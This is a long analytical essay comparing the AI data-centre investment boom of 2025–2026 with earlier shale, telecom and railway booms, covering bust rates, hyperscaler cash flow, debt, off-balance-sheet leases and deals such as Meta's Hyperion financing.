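Kupperman's case rests mainly on how quickly data centres lose value. His first essay, *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*, was named after the bankrupt fibre company. According to Futurism's *Cloud Burn*, it estimated that the AI data centres built in 2025 would lose $40 billion of value a year and bring in only $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue. In *An AI Addendum*, Kupperman concluded that he had been too generous. If the data centres last three to five years, he wrote, the industry would need $320 billion to $480 billion of revenue to break even on its 2025 spending, up from his earlier figure of $160 billion.

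The original figure of $40 billion a year assumes that roughly $400 billion of capex is spread over ten years, and the $160 billion of revenue needed to cover it assumes that only a quarter of revenue is left after running costs. A shorter life doubles or triples both the yearly depreciation and the revenue needed. If half of revenue were left instead, the revenue needed with the shorter life would drop to between $160 billion and $240 billion.

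Kupperman's estimate of the whole industry's actual revenue looks much too low. Google Cloud alone took in about $15 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or roughly $60 billion more a year. Some of that increase came from ordinary cloud services and from data centres built in other years, but it is the growth of only one company.

The investment firm Research Affiliates describes a pattern similar to the shale companies' endless drilling. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), it estimates that more than half of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex, then expected to be $650 billion, merely replaces obsolete hardware. The estimate makes more sense as a measure of how much value their older chips are losing. Half of $650 billion is $325 billion, about as much as the four largest hyperscalers spent on computing equipment in 2024 and 2025 combined, if such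 equipment made up half of their capex, and they clearly aren't discarding all of it.

Chips differ most from wells in how slowly their output declines. A Midland well produces less than a third as much oil after a year as it did at the start, while a year-old chip can do as much computing as when it was new, even if customers will pay less for it. API estimates that if companies had stopped all drilling at the end of 2025 in the Permian Basin, the largest shale region, its output would have dropped by 37 percent within a year. If the hyperscalers stopped buying chips, they would have nearly the same capacity a year later. An oil glut can therefore shrink fairly quickly once drilling stops, but a computing glut would last until demand caught up or the old chips cost more to run than they earned. In this respect, AI is closer to fibre than to shale.

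### Who can make them stop?

Hyperscalers usually answer such comparisons by pointing to their other profits. Fortune (2026) noted that this had reassured most investors "until recently". Tunguz reports that the five were expected to put 90 percent of their operating cash flow into AI data centres in 2026, compared with a historical average of 40 percent. That is still below shale's 110 to 120 percent, and hyperscalers don't need to keep buying chips to maintain their search or advertising income the way a shale company has to keep drilling.

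Gladwyn compares the hyperscalers to the oil giants, which could survive years of low returns and then buy weaker rivals. The hyperscalers may be in a better position than the giants were. The oil price crash reduced ExxonMobil's earnings from its oilfields worldwide, whereas cheaper computing wouldn't reduce what advertisers pay Google and might lower Google's costs. But a company that survives can still be a poor investment. ExxonMobil's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2014 and late 2020.

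Shale producers stopped when nobody would lend to them, but a company with a large advertising business can use its profits to keep building long after outside investors lose patience. Kupperman sees a warning sign in Alphabet's move from buying back its shares to selling new ones, its first major share sale since 2004. Investors will have more influence over how much the hyperscalers build if the companies need more outside money.

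Kupperman expects technology executives to be as stubborn as the oilmen, and points to how far Meta's shares had to fall before Mark Zuckerberg gave up on the metaverse, his costly virtual-reality project. The shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Meta then laid off 11,000 people and trimmed its spending plans while still making billions of dollars in profit, whereas many shale companies didn't change course until they were bankrupt.

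## How often have earlier building booms ended in a bust?

About three in four earlier building booms ended in a bust, according to a count published in November 2026 by William Gildea, who writes about AI investment for the newsletter Exponential View. He studied nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries, about 200 of which had booms that needed a physical buildout, such as railway track or power stations. The true rate could be closer to one in two, because historians remember crashes better than quiet successes. Neither figure can be used to predict when a bust will come.

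### From famous cases to a list of 200

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that earlier investment booms in canals, railways and the internet had ended in recessions, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). The BIS chose these three booms as precedents for a risk, so they don't show how often booms end in a bust.

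*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) uses a much broader list of 200 booms. Its busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak, so an investor who bought at the top of a typical bust needed a gain of 138 percent to recover the loss. The median covers only the booms that went bust, so the typical fall across all 200 was smaller.

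Their article doesn't define how big a rise counts as a boom or how big a fall counts as a bust, and these choices can change the result a great deal. Advisor Perspectives (2017) describes a study in which three Harvard economists counted a boom when an industry's shares more than doubled in two years, and a crash when they fell more than 40 percent in the next two. They found 40 booms in the American stock market since 1926, of which 21 ended in a crash. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then kept rising by 65 percent a year for three years.

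The crash rate also rose with the size of the earlier gain. About one in five industries that had beaten the market by at least 50 percentage points crashed, compared with about four in five of those that had beaten it by at least 150.

| Source | What it counts | Booms | Share that ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, in Axios | Famous investment booms | 3 | 100% |
| Warren and Gildea | Technology booms with a physical buildout | About 200 | About 75% |
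| Harvard economists, in Advisor Perspectives | Industries whose shares doubled in two years | 40 | 53% |

### How much could selection raise the rate?

A list of 200 booms in which three in four went bust contains 150 busts and 50 successes. If the list includes every bust but only half of the successes, there were actually 100 successes, and the bust rate was 60 percent. Even if the list is strongly biased towards failures and includes only a third of the successes, the bust rate was still 50 percent.

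Hindsight can add to the bias. A historian who calls a doubling in bicycle shares a boom when a crash follows may just describe a growing industry if the shares keep rising. The Harvard economists avoided this problem because their first rule used only prices from before the outcome.

The 200 booms also aren't independent of one another. The 1929 crash brought down shares in radio, aviation and electric power together, so a list with all three industries counts one crash three times. The bust rate may therefore partly measure how often whole stock markets crash.

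Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two traits with past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and companies are building with outside money, much of it debt. But companies in past busts built before they had paying customers, whereas Warren and Gildea estimate that AI revenue more than covers the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

It's hard to know how reassuring this difference is, because the article doesn't give the share of successful booms in which companies also built ahead of their customers. Suppose they did so in 120 of the 150 busts but only 20 of the 50 successes. Customers would then have come first in 60 booms, half of them busts, so AI's risk of a bust would fall from 75 percent to 50 percent. If companies had also built ahead in 40 of the 50 successes, customers would have come first in 30 busts and 10 successes, and the risk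 would still be 75 percent.

The historian Adam Tooze doubts that precedents are a good guide at all. He argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people facing something new tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings. His warning also applies to lists of past booms, since the economy eventually recovered from every bust on them.

### The rule of 25

In August 2026, the American financial magazine Barron's proposed a "rule of 25" to estimate how much further the AI boom could go (Barron's, 2026, republished in Chinese as *250年历史复盘*). According to this rule, the US economy can absorb spending on a new technology equal to about 25 percent of a year's GDP before a crash. Barron's puts the economy at about $10 billion a year early in the railway boom of the 1860s, and total railway spending had reached $2.5 billion by the crash of 1873. Companies spent about $1.5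 trillion on the internet in the late 1990s, in what Barron's describes as a $6 trillion economy. The magazine says the 1920s boom in electricity and industry also fits the rule.

TrendLabs' *The Bubble Can Be Right* puts today's economy at roughly $32 trillion, so the rule's 25 percent threshold would be about $8 trillion. Barron's counts $1.15 trillion of AI spending since the start of 2024, so by this rule a crash would be years away.

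The internet figure looks too low. American GDP was about $6 trillion in 1990, before most people had heard of the web, and more than $10 trillion in 2000, when the boom ended. Barron's $10 billion figure for the railway era looks too high. The historian Liaquat Ahamed writes that railway spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. That implies an economy of only slightly more than $8 billion, several years after the date of Barron's figure.

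| Boom | Total spending | Share of Barron's GDP figure | Share of GDP at the end of the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, to 1873 | $2.5 billion | 25% | About 30% |
| Internet, to 2000 | $1.5 trillion | 25% | About 15% |

Measured against GDP at the end of each boom, one share is twice the other. Applying them to the same $32 trillion economy gives a limit for AI spending of between about $4.8 trillion and $9.6 trillion. Barron's expects the big technology companies to spend about $2 trillion over the next two years. At that pace, AI spending would pass the lower limit in 2030 and the higher one in 2035.

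The rule also compares several years of spending with one year of output. A country that spends 5 percent of its GDP on houses every year spends the equivalent of 25 percent of one year's GDP every five years, usually without a crash. Ahamed estimates that railway construction averaged about 2.5 percent of American GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. That adds up to 50 percent over the two decades, twice the supposed limit, and the economy absorbed it, though there were crashes during that time.

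The result also depends on what counts as part of the technology. Telecom carriers' $500 billion of investment in the late 1990s was only about 5 percent of GDP in 2000, so Barron's must have included far more than their networks to reach $1.5 trillion. All three of its cases are booms that crashed. To test for a limit, Barron's would also need booms that stayed below 25 percent and booms that passed it without crashing. TrendLabs, which likes the comparison, concedes that it isn't really a rule and that trouble could start at $4 trillion or not until after $10 trillion.

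Barron's concluded that AI shares probably had further to rise. In November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its worst week since 2020, when AI spending was still far below the supposed limit of $8 trillion. Construction could continue for several more years, but the fall shows that investors can lose heavily long before spending reaches that limit.

### Britain's railway mania

The railway boom may be the closest precedent for AI. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, argues that most financial bubbles grow out of one or more of four things: government policy, new technology, property and credit. AI involves all four, and he thinks the railway boom may be the only earlier one that did.

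Britain's largest railway boom came in the 1840s. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line between 1844 and 1847, but companies never built about a third of it. Investors could usually buy a share by paying a small deposit and promising to pay the rest later. If the price of a £100 share rose to £110, an investor who had paid a £10 deposit could sell for a £10 profit, doubling their money. But an investor who kept the share still owed £90, which the company could demand whenever it needed money for construction.

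Odlyzko, the mathematician who had checked the telecom industry's traffic forecasts, argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that investors in this boom had reliable figures showing that demand would be too low to produce the profits they expected. They ignored those figures for several years, until the lines opened.

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and about 6,000 in 1850. For traffic per mile to hold steady, total traffic had to triple in seven years, or grow by about 17 percent a year. Growth that fast was hard to achieve when the first companies had already taken many of the best routes.

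Share prices started to fall in the autumn of 1845, when the Bank of England raised interest rates. Companies then demanded the money that shareholders still owed, and many investors had to sell other shares to pay. In 1847, bad harvests forced Britain to import grain and pay for it in gold, which helped cause a wider financial crisis. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their value.

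Investors had some reason for their confidence. Many observers had ridiculed Britain's smaller railway mania of the 1830s, but it turned out well for patient shareholders. Odlyzko argues that this success helped cause the disaster of the 1840s. It also made critics easier to dismiss, because earlier warnings had been wrong.

Some economic historians accept that shareholders lost money but reject his view that investors were deluded. They find that share prices followed dividends, growth and risk throughout the boom, so investors may have made reasonable forecasts that turned out badly.

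A third boom followed in the 1860s and added about as much track as the second. Odlyzko (2022) writes in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that companies raised the money through complicated financing and unclear accounts. The boom ended after Overend, Gurney, a large London finance house, failed in 1866. Britain's three railway booms therefore produced one success and two busts, but they cover only one country and one technology.

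Competition left Britain with an inefficient railway network, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks a central plan would probably have been worse. Few people at the time understood how railways would affect economic growth, and the planners would have made the same mistakes as most other people.

### Jay Cooke and the panic of 1873

In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, Thompson (2025) interviews Richard White, a historian of the transcontinental railways, about the American boom. The boom began when Congress supported a line to the Pacific to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. White says experienced railwaymen in the East calculated that the western lines would have too little traffic to ever pay for themselves. Congress had to double the subsidies in 1864 before anyone would build.

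White says the promoters knew little about running trains but a lot about getting subsidies and loans. They did favours for politicians and borrowed against their equipment, their track, the land the government had given them and even their future profits. Investors were wary, so a $100 bond might sell for only $75 or $80. At $75, a company that needed $75 million had to promise to repay $100 million. If the bonds paid 6 percent interest on their face value, the company was paying 8 percent on the cash it received.

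The US railway network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Ahamed writes that companies had built competing lines along the same routes, and that much of the new track ran through thinly populated states with little traffic. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. The companies had financed more than three-quarters of the construction with bonds, and they owed interest on those bonds however little traffic they carried.

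Many buyers of American bonds were European. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war, and two years of turmoil in European markets made these investors less willing to buy. Jay Cooke, America's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railroad from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873, he had raised only $14 million.

Cooke started lending the railway his own bank's money. His depositors could withdraw their savings at any time, but a half-built railway couldn't repay him for years. On 18 September 1873, the large New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years, a third of the country's railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

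According to EconoFact, the crash came when more railway bonds were for sale than investors wanted to buy. Empty trains made this financial problem much worse, because railways without traffic had little to offer new lenders. With plenty of traffic, they might have found new lenders once markets calmed down.

Ahamed sees a similar danger for AI. In June 2026, he argued that war in the Middle East was raising the cost of borrowing just as technology companies were starting to need outside money, much as the Franco-Prussian War had hurt the railways. He doesn't expect a crash to end AI development, though. The panic of 1873 delayed the American railway network by about five years, and two more booms followed, both ending in busts.

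### A high rate doesn't give a date

The railways' weaknesses were visible years before they failed. A rise in British interest rates in 1845 set off one collapse, and a generation later a European war set off another by cutting off lending to American borrowers. OPEC's decision in 2014 to keep pumping set off the collapse in shale. Tavis McCourt, a strategist at the investment bank Raymond James, told Barron's that booms end only after an outside shock. If he is right, forecasters would have to predict that shock to know when a boom will end.

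A boom that will probably end in a bust can still be unlikely to do so soon. If the chance of a bust is 13 percent every year, the chance of one within ten years is 75 percent, about the same as Gildea's rate, but the chance within two years is only 24 percent.

Acting too early on a warning of a bust can also be costly. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The Nasdaq went on to almost quadruple before peaking in March 2000. By October 2002 it was lower than on the day he spoke, but few investors could have waited nearly six years for that fall.

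Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors, to try to narrow down the timing. *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, reports that the bank tested five warning signs and found three of them in AI. The leading shares had doubled in two years, had beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 percent, and were unusually expensive relative to their long-run earnings. In past cycles with three warning signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 percent.

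The bank also found that information-technology shares peaked relative to the market a median of about 5.4 years after a technology's launch. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that would be the spring of 2028. But for half of the earlier technologies the peak came sooner, and AI shares may have peaked already, in June 2026. The median is based on only 19 technologies, so adding a few others could easily shift it by a year or more.

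Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the bank's analysts as saying that history doesn't necessarily point to an imminent crash. They say past busts usually followed a recession or a shortage of funding, and they think both are unlikely soon. They may be underestimating the risk of a funding shortage. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the US government was paying almost 5 percent on ten-year borrowing in November, and that the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates.

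### Falling shares and busy computers

A share price depends on the profits investors expect for many years ahead, so it can fall sharply while customers are still buying. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $10 a share next year. If investors expect that payment to grow by 4 percent a year and want an 8 percent return, the share is worth $250. If they then expect 2 percent growth and want a 9 percent return, it's worth $143. The price falls 43 percent, although next year's payment is the same and customers may be using the company's computers just as much.

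Something similar happened in November 2026, when Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its shares still fell 23 percent in a week. The fall was partly due to a scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Croucher argues that the wider sell-off reflected investors' doubts about how companies were paying for AI, and that the technology could do well even if many of its investors didn't.

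*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compares how far seven technology companies' shares fell in 2026 and in 2000. Oracle was down 60 percent from its high in 2026, compared with 37 percent in 2000, while Nvidia was down 48 percent, compared with 62 percent. The median fall was 53 percent in 2026 and 54 percent in 2000. Shares therefore fell by similar amounts in 2000, when most of the country's optical fibre was idle, and in 2026, when cloud companies couldn't meet demand. A fall in share prices alone can't show whether the new capacity is being used, though investors might still be right that it will earn too little later.

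For the same reason, Gildea's 58 percent is limited evidence of overbuilding. Like the telecom and shale shareholders' losses, it includes paper gains from the boom, and a company's shares can be wildly overpriced even if it builds a sensible amount.

A bust also doesn't stop people from using what the companies built. In the magazine FA, the economist William Janeway (2025) calls the railway, electricity and internet booms "productive bubbles" because speculators paid for networks that later generations needed. But a useful railway network can still contain wasted track. Where two lines ran between the same towns and one could have carried all the traffic, the second added little except lower fares.

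Shareholders can do well if they wait long enough. *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026), from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes a UBS study of markets since 1900, which found that American railway shares had beaten the overall market. Technology shares returned 14.1 percent a year over the last 29 years, compared with 10 percent for the market, enough to turn $100 into about $4,600 instead of $1,600. But the railway result is less encouraging for anyone who pays for a new network, because the study starts after the panics of 1873 and 1893 had wiped out many of the people who financed the track.

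## Is the AI buildout financed more safely than the earlier booms?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are financing their data centres more safely than the telecom carriers financed their fibre. The four companies owe much less relative to their sales than the carriers did, and their older businesses would keep earning money even if AI customers disappeared. Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and many of the funds that lend to data-centre developers are in a weaker position. Even the four largest companies are taking more risk than they did a year ago, because their own cash no longer covers everything they build.

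### When the cash ran out

The telecom carriers borrowed to build, while the hyperscalers, which are profitable, had little debt and paid with their own money until recently. People who reject the telecom comparison usually cite this difference. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, writes in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that the hyperscalers issued only about $28 billion of bonds a year on average from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 alone, the four largest spent more than $200 billion on capex.

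*AI Overdrive* (Cingari, 2026) reports that in February 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts expected capex to take 92 percent of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year. Spending soon exceeded that forecast. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) finds that the five hyperscalers' capex was $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow before in Ehsan's data, which start in 2011. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to do so for the full year as well.

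| Period | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 66% |
| 2026, Goldman Sachs' forecast in February | 92% |
| January–September 2026 | 103% |

The 2025 figure is derived from Ehsan's numbers for dividends, share buybacks and free cash flow. Capex doubled in a year, while operating cash flow rose 29 percent. Fitzgerald's total of $62 billion in free cash flow over twelve months doesn't contradict this, because it leaves out Oracle and includes the last quarter of 2025.

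Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' capex at 92 percent of their cash flow, a higher share than during the dotcom boom. PIMCO (2026), a large bond investor, found that capex takes a smaller share of cash flow at the hyperscalers than it did at the telecom companies of the late 1990s. The two firms probably used different companies for the earlier period. PIMCO also made its comparison in May, when analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend $690 billion in 2026. The companies now plan to spend about $800 billion.

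The companies first freed up cash for the extra spending by returning less money to shareholders. Cingari reports that buybacks took 43 percent of the hyperscalers' cash flow at the start of 2023 and 16 percent by February 2026. By Ehsan's figures, the share was 2.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Dividends, which cost $37 billion over those months, are the only sizable payout left to cut. If capex keeps growing faster than cash flow, the companies will have to cover the difference with savings or money from outside investors.

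The five companies' free cash flow differs a great deal. The table shows it in billions of dollars for the latest quarter, which ended in August for Oracle and in September for the others. Oracle's figure comes from *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026), and the other four come from 陆.

| Company | Free cash flow | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
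|---|---|---|
| Amazon | –33.5 | Over 100% |
| Alphabet | –9.1 | 121% |
| Oracle | –5.4 | 123% |
| Meta | –2.1 | 106% |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | 68% |

Amazon's decline was the steepest. Its free cash flow for the previous twelve months was minus $7.6 billion in June, according to CFO Dive, and minus $42.4 billion in September. Microsoft's 68 percent includes only cash payments, and adding its new finance leases raises the share to 78 percent. Oracle took in $23.1 billion from operations on sales of $19.3 billion, probably because customers paid for capacity in advance. Without those payments, its deficit would have been larger.

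Negative free cash flow is much less urgent for Meta than it was for a telecom carrier in 2001. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, notes that Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover deficits like the latest one for almost ten years. But the deficits may grow. 陆 reports that S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

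### Bonds, shares and unbuilt data centres

The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their earlier average. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, or about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

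The five companies have raised far more than this year's shortfall. Their negative free cash flow and payments to shareholders came to about $65 billion over nine months. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that they had already raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares by June. Alphabet was $9 billion short in the third quarter and raised $41 billion. Some of the money will have repaid old debt or bought stakes in other companies, but the five also seem to be borrowing ahead for 2027.

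Other companies are borrowing for AI too. The US Federal Reserve counts more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 as of October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Most of it was issued by technology companies with investment-grade ratings, which lenders consider likely to repay. In the telecom boom, much of the borrowing was in junk bonds. But lenders can be wrong about who will repay. WorldCom kept its investment-grade rating until May 2002, two months before it went bankrupt.

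Larger obligations don't count as debt. When a hyperscaler signs a lease on a developer's unfinished data centre, its balance sheet shows no liability until the lease starts. PIMCO added up these future payments from company filings and got $822 billion this spring, up from $675 billion at the end of February. The Economist, quoted in gulzar05's *Update on the AI spending boom* (2026), gave almost the same total and put it at $270 billion a year earlier.

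The developer can borrow against the signed lease. The lenders then rely mostly on the hyperscaler's promise to pay rent, although the loan appears in the developer's accounts.

Hyperscalers have also signed take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for chips, power or computing even if it doesn't use them. The Federal Reserve puts these contracts, together with guarantees, at more than $2 trillion for the five hyperscalers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

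| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers' bonds, expected for 2026 | Morningstar |
| Over $680 billion | All debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, by October | Lichtenberg |
| Over $800 billion | Seven companies' debt, expected by the end of 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Over $1 trillion | The same seven companies' leases that haven't started | Lichtenberg |
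| Over $2 trillion | Their take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Lichtenberg |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt and commitments combined | Morningstar |

The last four rows overlap, and the largest totals overstate the burden. The Federal Reserve counts every future payment at its full amount, so a lease of $10 million a year for 20 years counts as $200 million. At 6 percent interest, a company would need about $115 million today to make all those payments. A company may never have to pay anything on a guarantee. A commitment to buy chips next year will be included in next year's capex, so adding it to the spending plans counts it twice.

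The leases look affordable for the five companies as a group. If $1 trillion of rent falls due over 15 years, it costs $67 billion a year, or about 9 percent of their combined operating cash flow at the current rate. The contracts matter more because they make it harder for the companies to cut spending. A company that pays as it goes can cancel next year's data centres when demand weakens, but one that has signed leases and take-or-pay contracts has to keep paying. Shale producers had the same problem with their pipeline contracts when the oil price fell.

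Investors outside the technology companies will probably supply an even larger share in future. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) said that AI infrastructure spending might exceed $5 trillion over the next five years, and that about half would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expected $800 billion of it to come from private credit by 2028, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. These loans rarely trade, and the funds disclose less about them than a company does about its bonds.

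### How Meta financed Hyperion

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns an asset and borrows against it, often keeping the debt off the accounts of the company that uses the asset. The best-known example in AI is the vehicle for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes how it works.

Meta started as the sole owner, then sold 80 percent of the project for about $2.5 billion to funds run by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm. In October 2025, the new joint venture, named Beignet, raised $27 billion by selling bonds. Fortune (2025) reported that the investment firm BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

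Beignet uses the money to build the campus, which will cost around $30 billion and draw about two gigawatts of power. Meta will move in as the only tenant in 2029, and Beignet will use Meta's rent to pay its bondholders until 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that for a typical campus, two gigawatts of buildings and power equipment cost about $26 billion, and the computers to fill them cost another $56 billion. The $30 billion therefore seems to cover little more than the buildings and power, so Meta will presumably have to pay for most of the chips separately.

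Bondholders wanted 20 years of rent, but Meta didn't want to commit to one site for that long. They settled on five leases of four years each, which lets Meta leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045. In return, Meta guaranteed that if it leaves and the campus sells for less than an agreed minimum, it will pay the difference. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* reports that the guarantee covers the first 16 years, which is just long enough to include all four dates.

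Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when Beignet still owes $18 billion, and the guaranteed minimum is also $18 billion. If the campus sells for $10 billion, Meta pays the $8 billion difference and the bondholders get all their money back. Blue Owl's funds get nothing from the sale, because lenders come before owners. The bondholders lose money only if Meta can't or won't pay.

Meta also carries much of the construction risk, according to *Study: META & Blue Owl JV*, an investment newsletter's analysis of the deal.

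| If this happens | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Construction runs up to 5 percent over budget | The joint venture |
| Construction runs further over budget | Meta, for the amount above 5 percent |
| The campus opens late | Meta pays full rent from June 2029 and gets credits back gradually |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells below the guaranteed value | Meta, up to the guaranteed value |
| Meta leaves and can't honour the guarantee | The bondholders |

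Meta has therefore kept most of the risk while leaving the debt out of its accounts. Beignet's debt equals about 90 percent of the project's value, while Meta's own debt was 25 percent on a comparable measure at the end of 2025. Under American accounting rules, Meta doesn't yet have to record the later leases or the guarantee as liabilities. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to pay for one or the other. That's slightly too strong, since Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for a good price. But Meta is most likely to leave when there is surplus computing capacity, and few buyers will want a huge data centre then.

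Credit analysts recognized that Meta was behind the debt, and Standard & Poor's rated the bonds only one notch below Meta's own. Investors still wanted 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The difference adds about $270 million to the first year's interest and more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it like a software company, and might stop doing so if its balance sheet were full of buildings and debt.

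### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Vendor financing has returned in a different form. Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers, while Nvidia and the cloud companies mostly buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend heavily on chips and computing. In OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, Nvidia committed $30 billion and Amazon up to $50 billion.

Suppose an oven maker buys $400,000 of new shares in a bakery, which spends the money on the oven maker's products. The oven maker has financed its own sale, as it would have with a loan. But the bakery owes no interest and can't default on shares, so it is less likely to fail than if it had borrowed. If it does fail, the oven maker will probably lose the full $400,000, because lenders get paid before shareholders.

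Shares can also raise the supplier's profits in a way that loans can't. If another investor later pays twice as much for the bakery's shares, the oven maker can report a $400,000 gain on top of its sale. Amazon reported almost $16 billion of "other income" in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half its net profit, largely because its stakes in AI companies had risen in value, according to gulzar05.

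The new vendor financing is much larger in dollars than the old. Lucent's and Nortel's commitments to their customers would together be roughly $21 billion at today's prices, while Nvidia's commitment to OpenAI alone is $30 billion. But Nvidia is also much larger. Lucent's commitments equalled 21 percent of its 1999 revenue, while $30 billion is between 6 and 7 percent of a year's revenue for Nvidia at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia could lose the whole investment and still be very profitable, provided that its other customers kept buying.

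Chipmakers have also started to guarantee their customers' debts or purchases, which requires no money upfront. The Federal Reserve found that makers of AI chips often promise lenders a minimum resale value for the chips, according to Yicai. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, can't sell to anyone else by early 2032.

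In the largest such deal that Chicago Booth describes, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle in June 2026 to raise $35 billion of debt. The vehicle buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover any shortfall for the senior lenders, who get paid first. The junior lenders can rely only on the chips' value.

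That deal is larger than the telecom industry's entire vendor financing of $25 billion to $33 billion in late 2000, though it is smaller after adjusting for inflation. Broadcom is risking less than the full $35 billion because its promise doesn't cover the junior debt and the used chips would be worth something.

Hepp worries most that Broadcom would have to pay just when AI companies were failing, used chips were cheap, and it was struggling to sell new ones. He compares this with the bond insurers of 2008, which had guaranteed so many similar debts that they couldn't pay when those debts went bad at the same time.

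PIMCO adds that when a supplier funds its customers' purchases, those sales aren't good evidence of demand. The telecom boom had a similar but more serious problem, because carriers treated their own cables as proof of traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic have many paying customers, so only part of what they spend comes from their suppliers.

### Strong companies, weaker borrowers

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) makes the best case that the financing is still sound. It measures how fast companies are expanding by dividing capex by depreciation. A company with a ratio of one is spending about as much as its assets lose in value each year. A bakery that buys $400,000 of ovens and charges $80,000 of depreciation has a ratio of five. S&P Global finds that the ratio is now higher than at the dotcom peak, but that the buildout hasn't developed the financial weaknesses of that time.

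Its evidence is that large American companies started with far more cash. In 2021, the companies in the S&P 500 share index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, about three times the ratio at the dotcom peak. That cushion has been shrinking since, partly because of spending on AI.

However, an average for 500 companies can hide large differences between them. Cash at a drug company or a supermarket chain doesn't help Oracle pay its lenders. The five hyperscalers accounted for 30 percent of the index's capex in 2025, and analysts expect them to reach 52 percent by 2028. S&P Global says the main risk is the move from cash to debt before the investments have paid off, and the third-quarter results showed that this move was well under way.

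Van Nieuwerburgh and the Bank of England worry about risks that company accounts leave out. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that special-purpose vehicles move risk around without removing it and allow much more borrowing against each building. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

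These views are compatible because S&P Global mostly describes the companies with the most cash, while the other two cover everyone connected to them. The borrowers differ widely in how much debt they have relative to annual sales.

| Borrower | Obligations | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| US telecom industry, around 2001 | About $1 trillion of debt | Over 300% |
| Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Over $800 billion of debt | Under 40% |
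| Hyperscalers, with all commitments | Over $4 trillion | About 200% |
| Oracle | $118 billion of long-term debt | About 150% |

Even the Bank of England's $4 trillion, which includes guarantees that may never cost anything, is smaller relative to sales than the telecom industry's ordinary debt was. The four largest hyperscalers could also stop most new building and use their cash flow to pay what they owe. If AI disappoints, their bondholders will probably be repaid, though their shareholders could lose a great deal.

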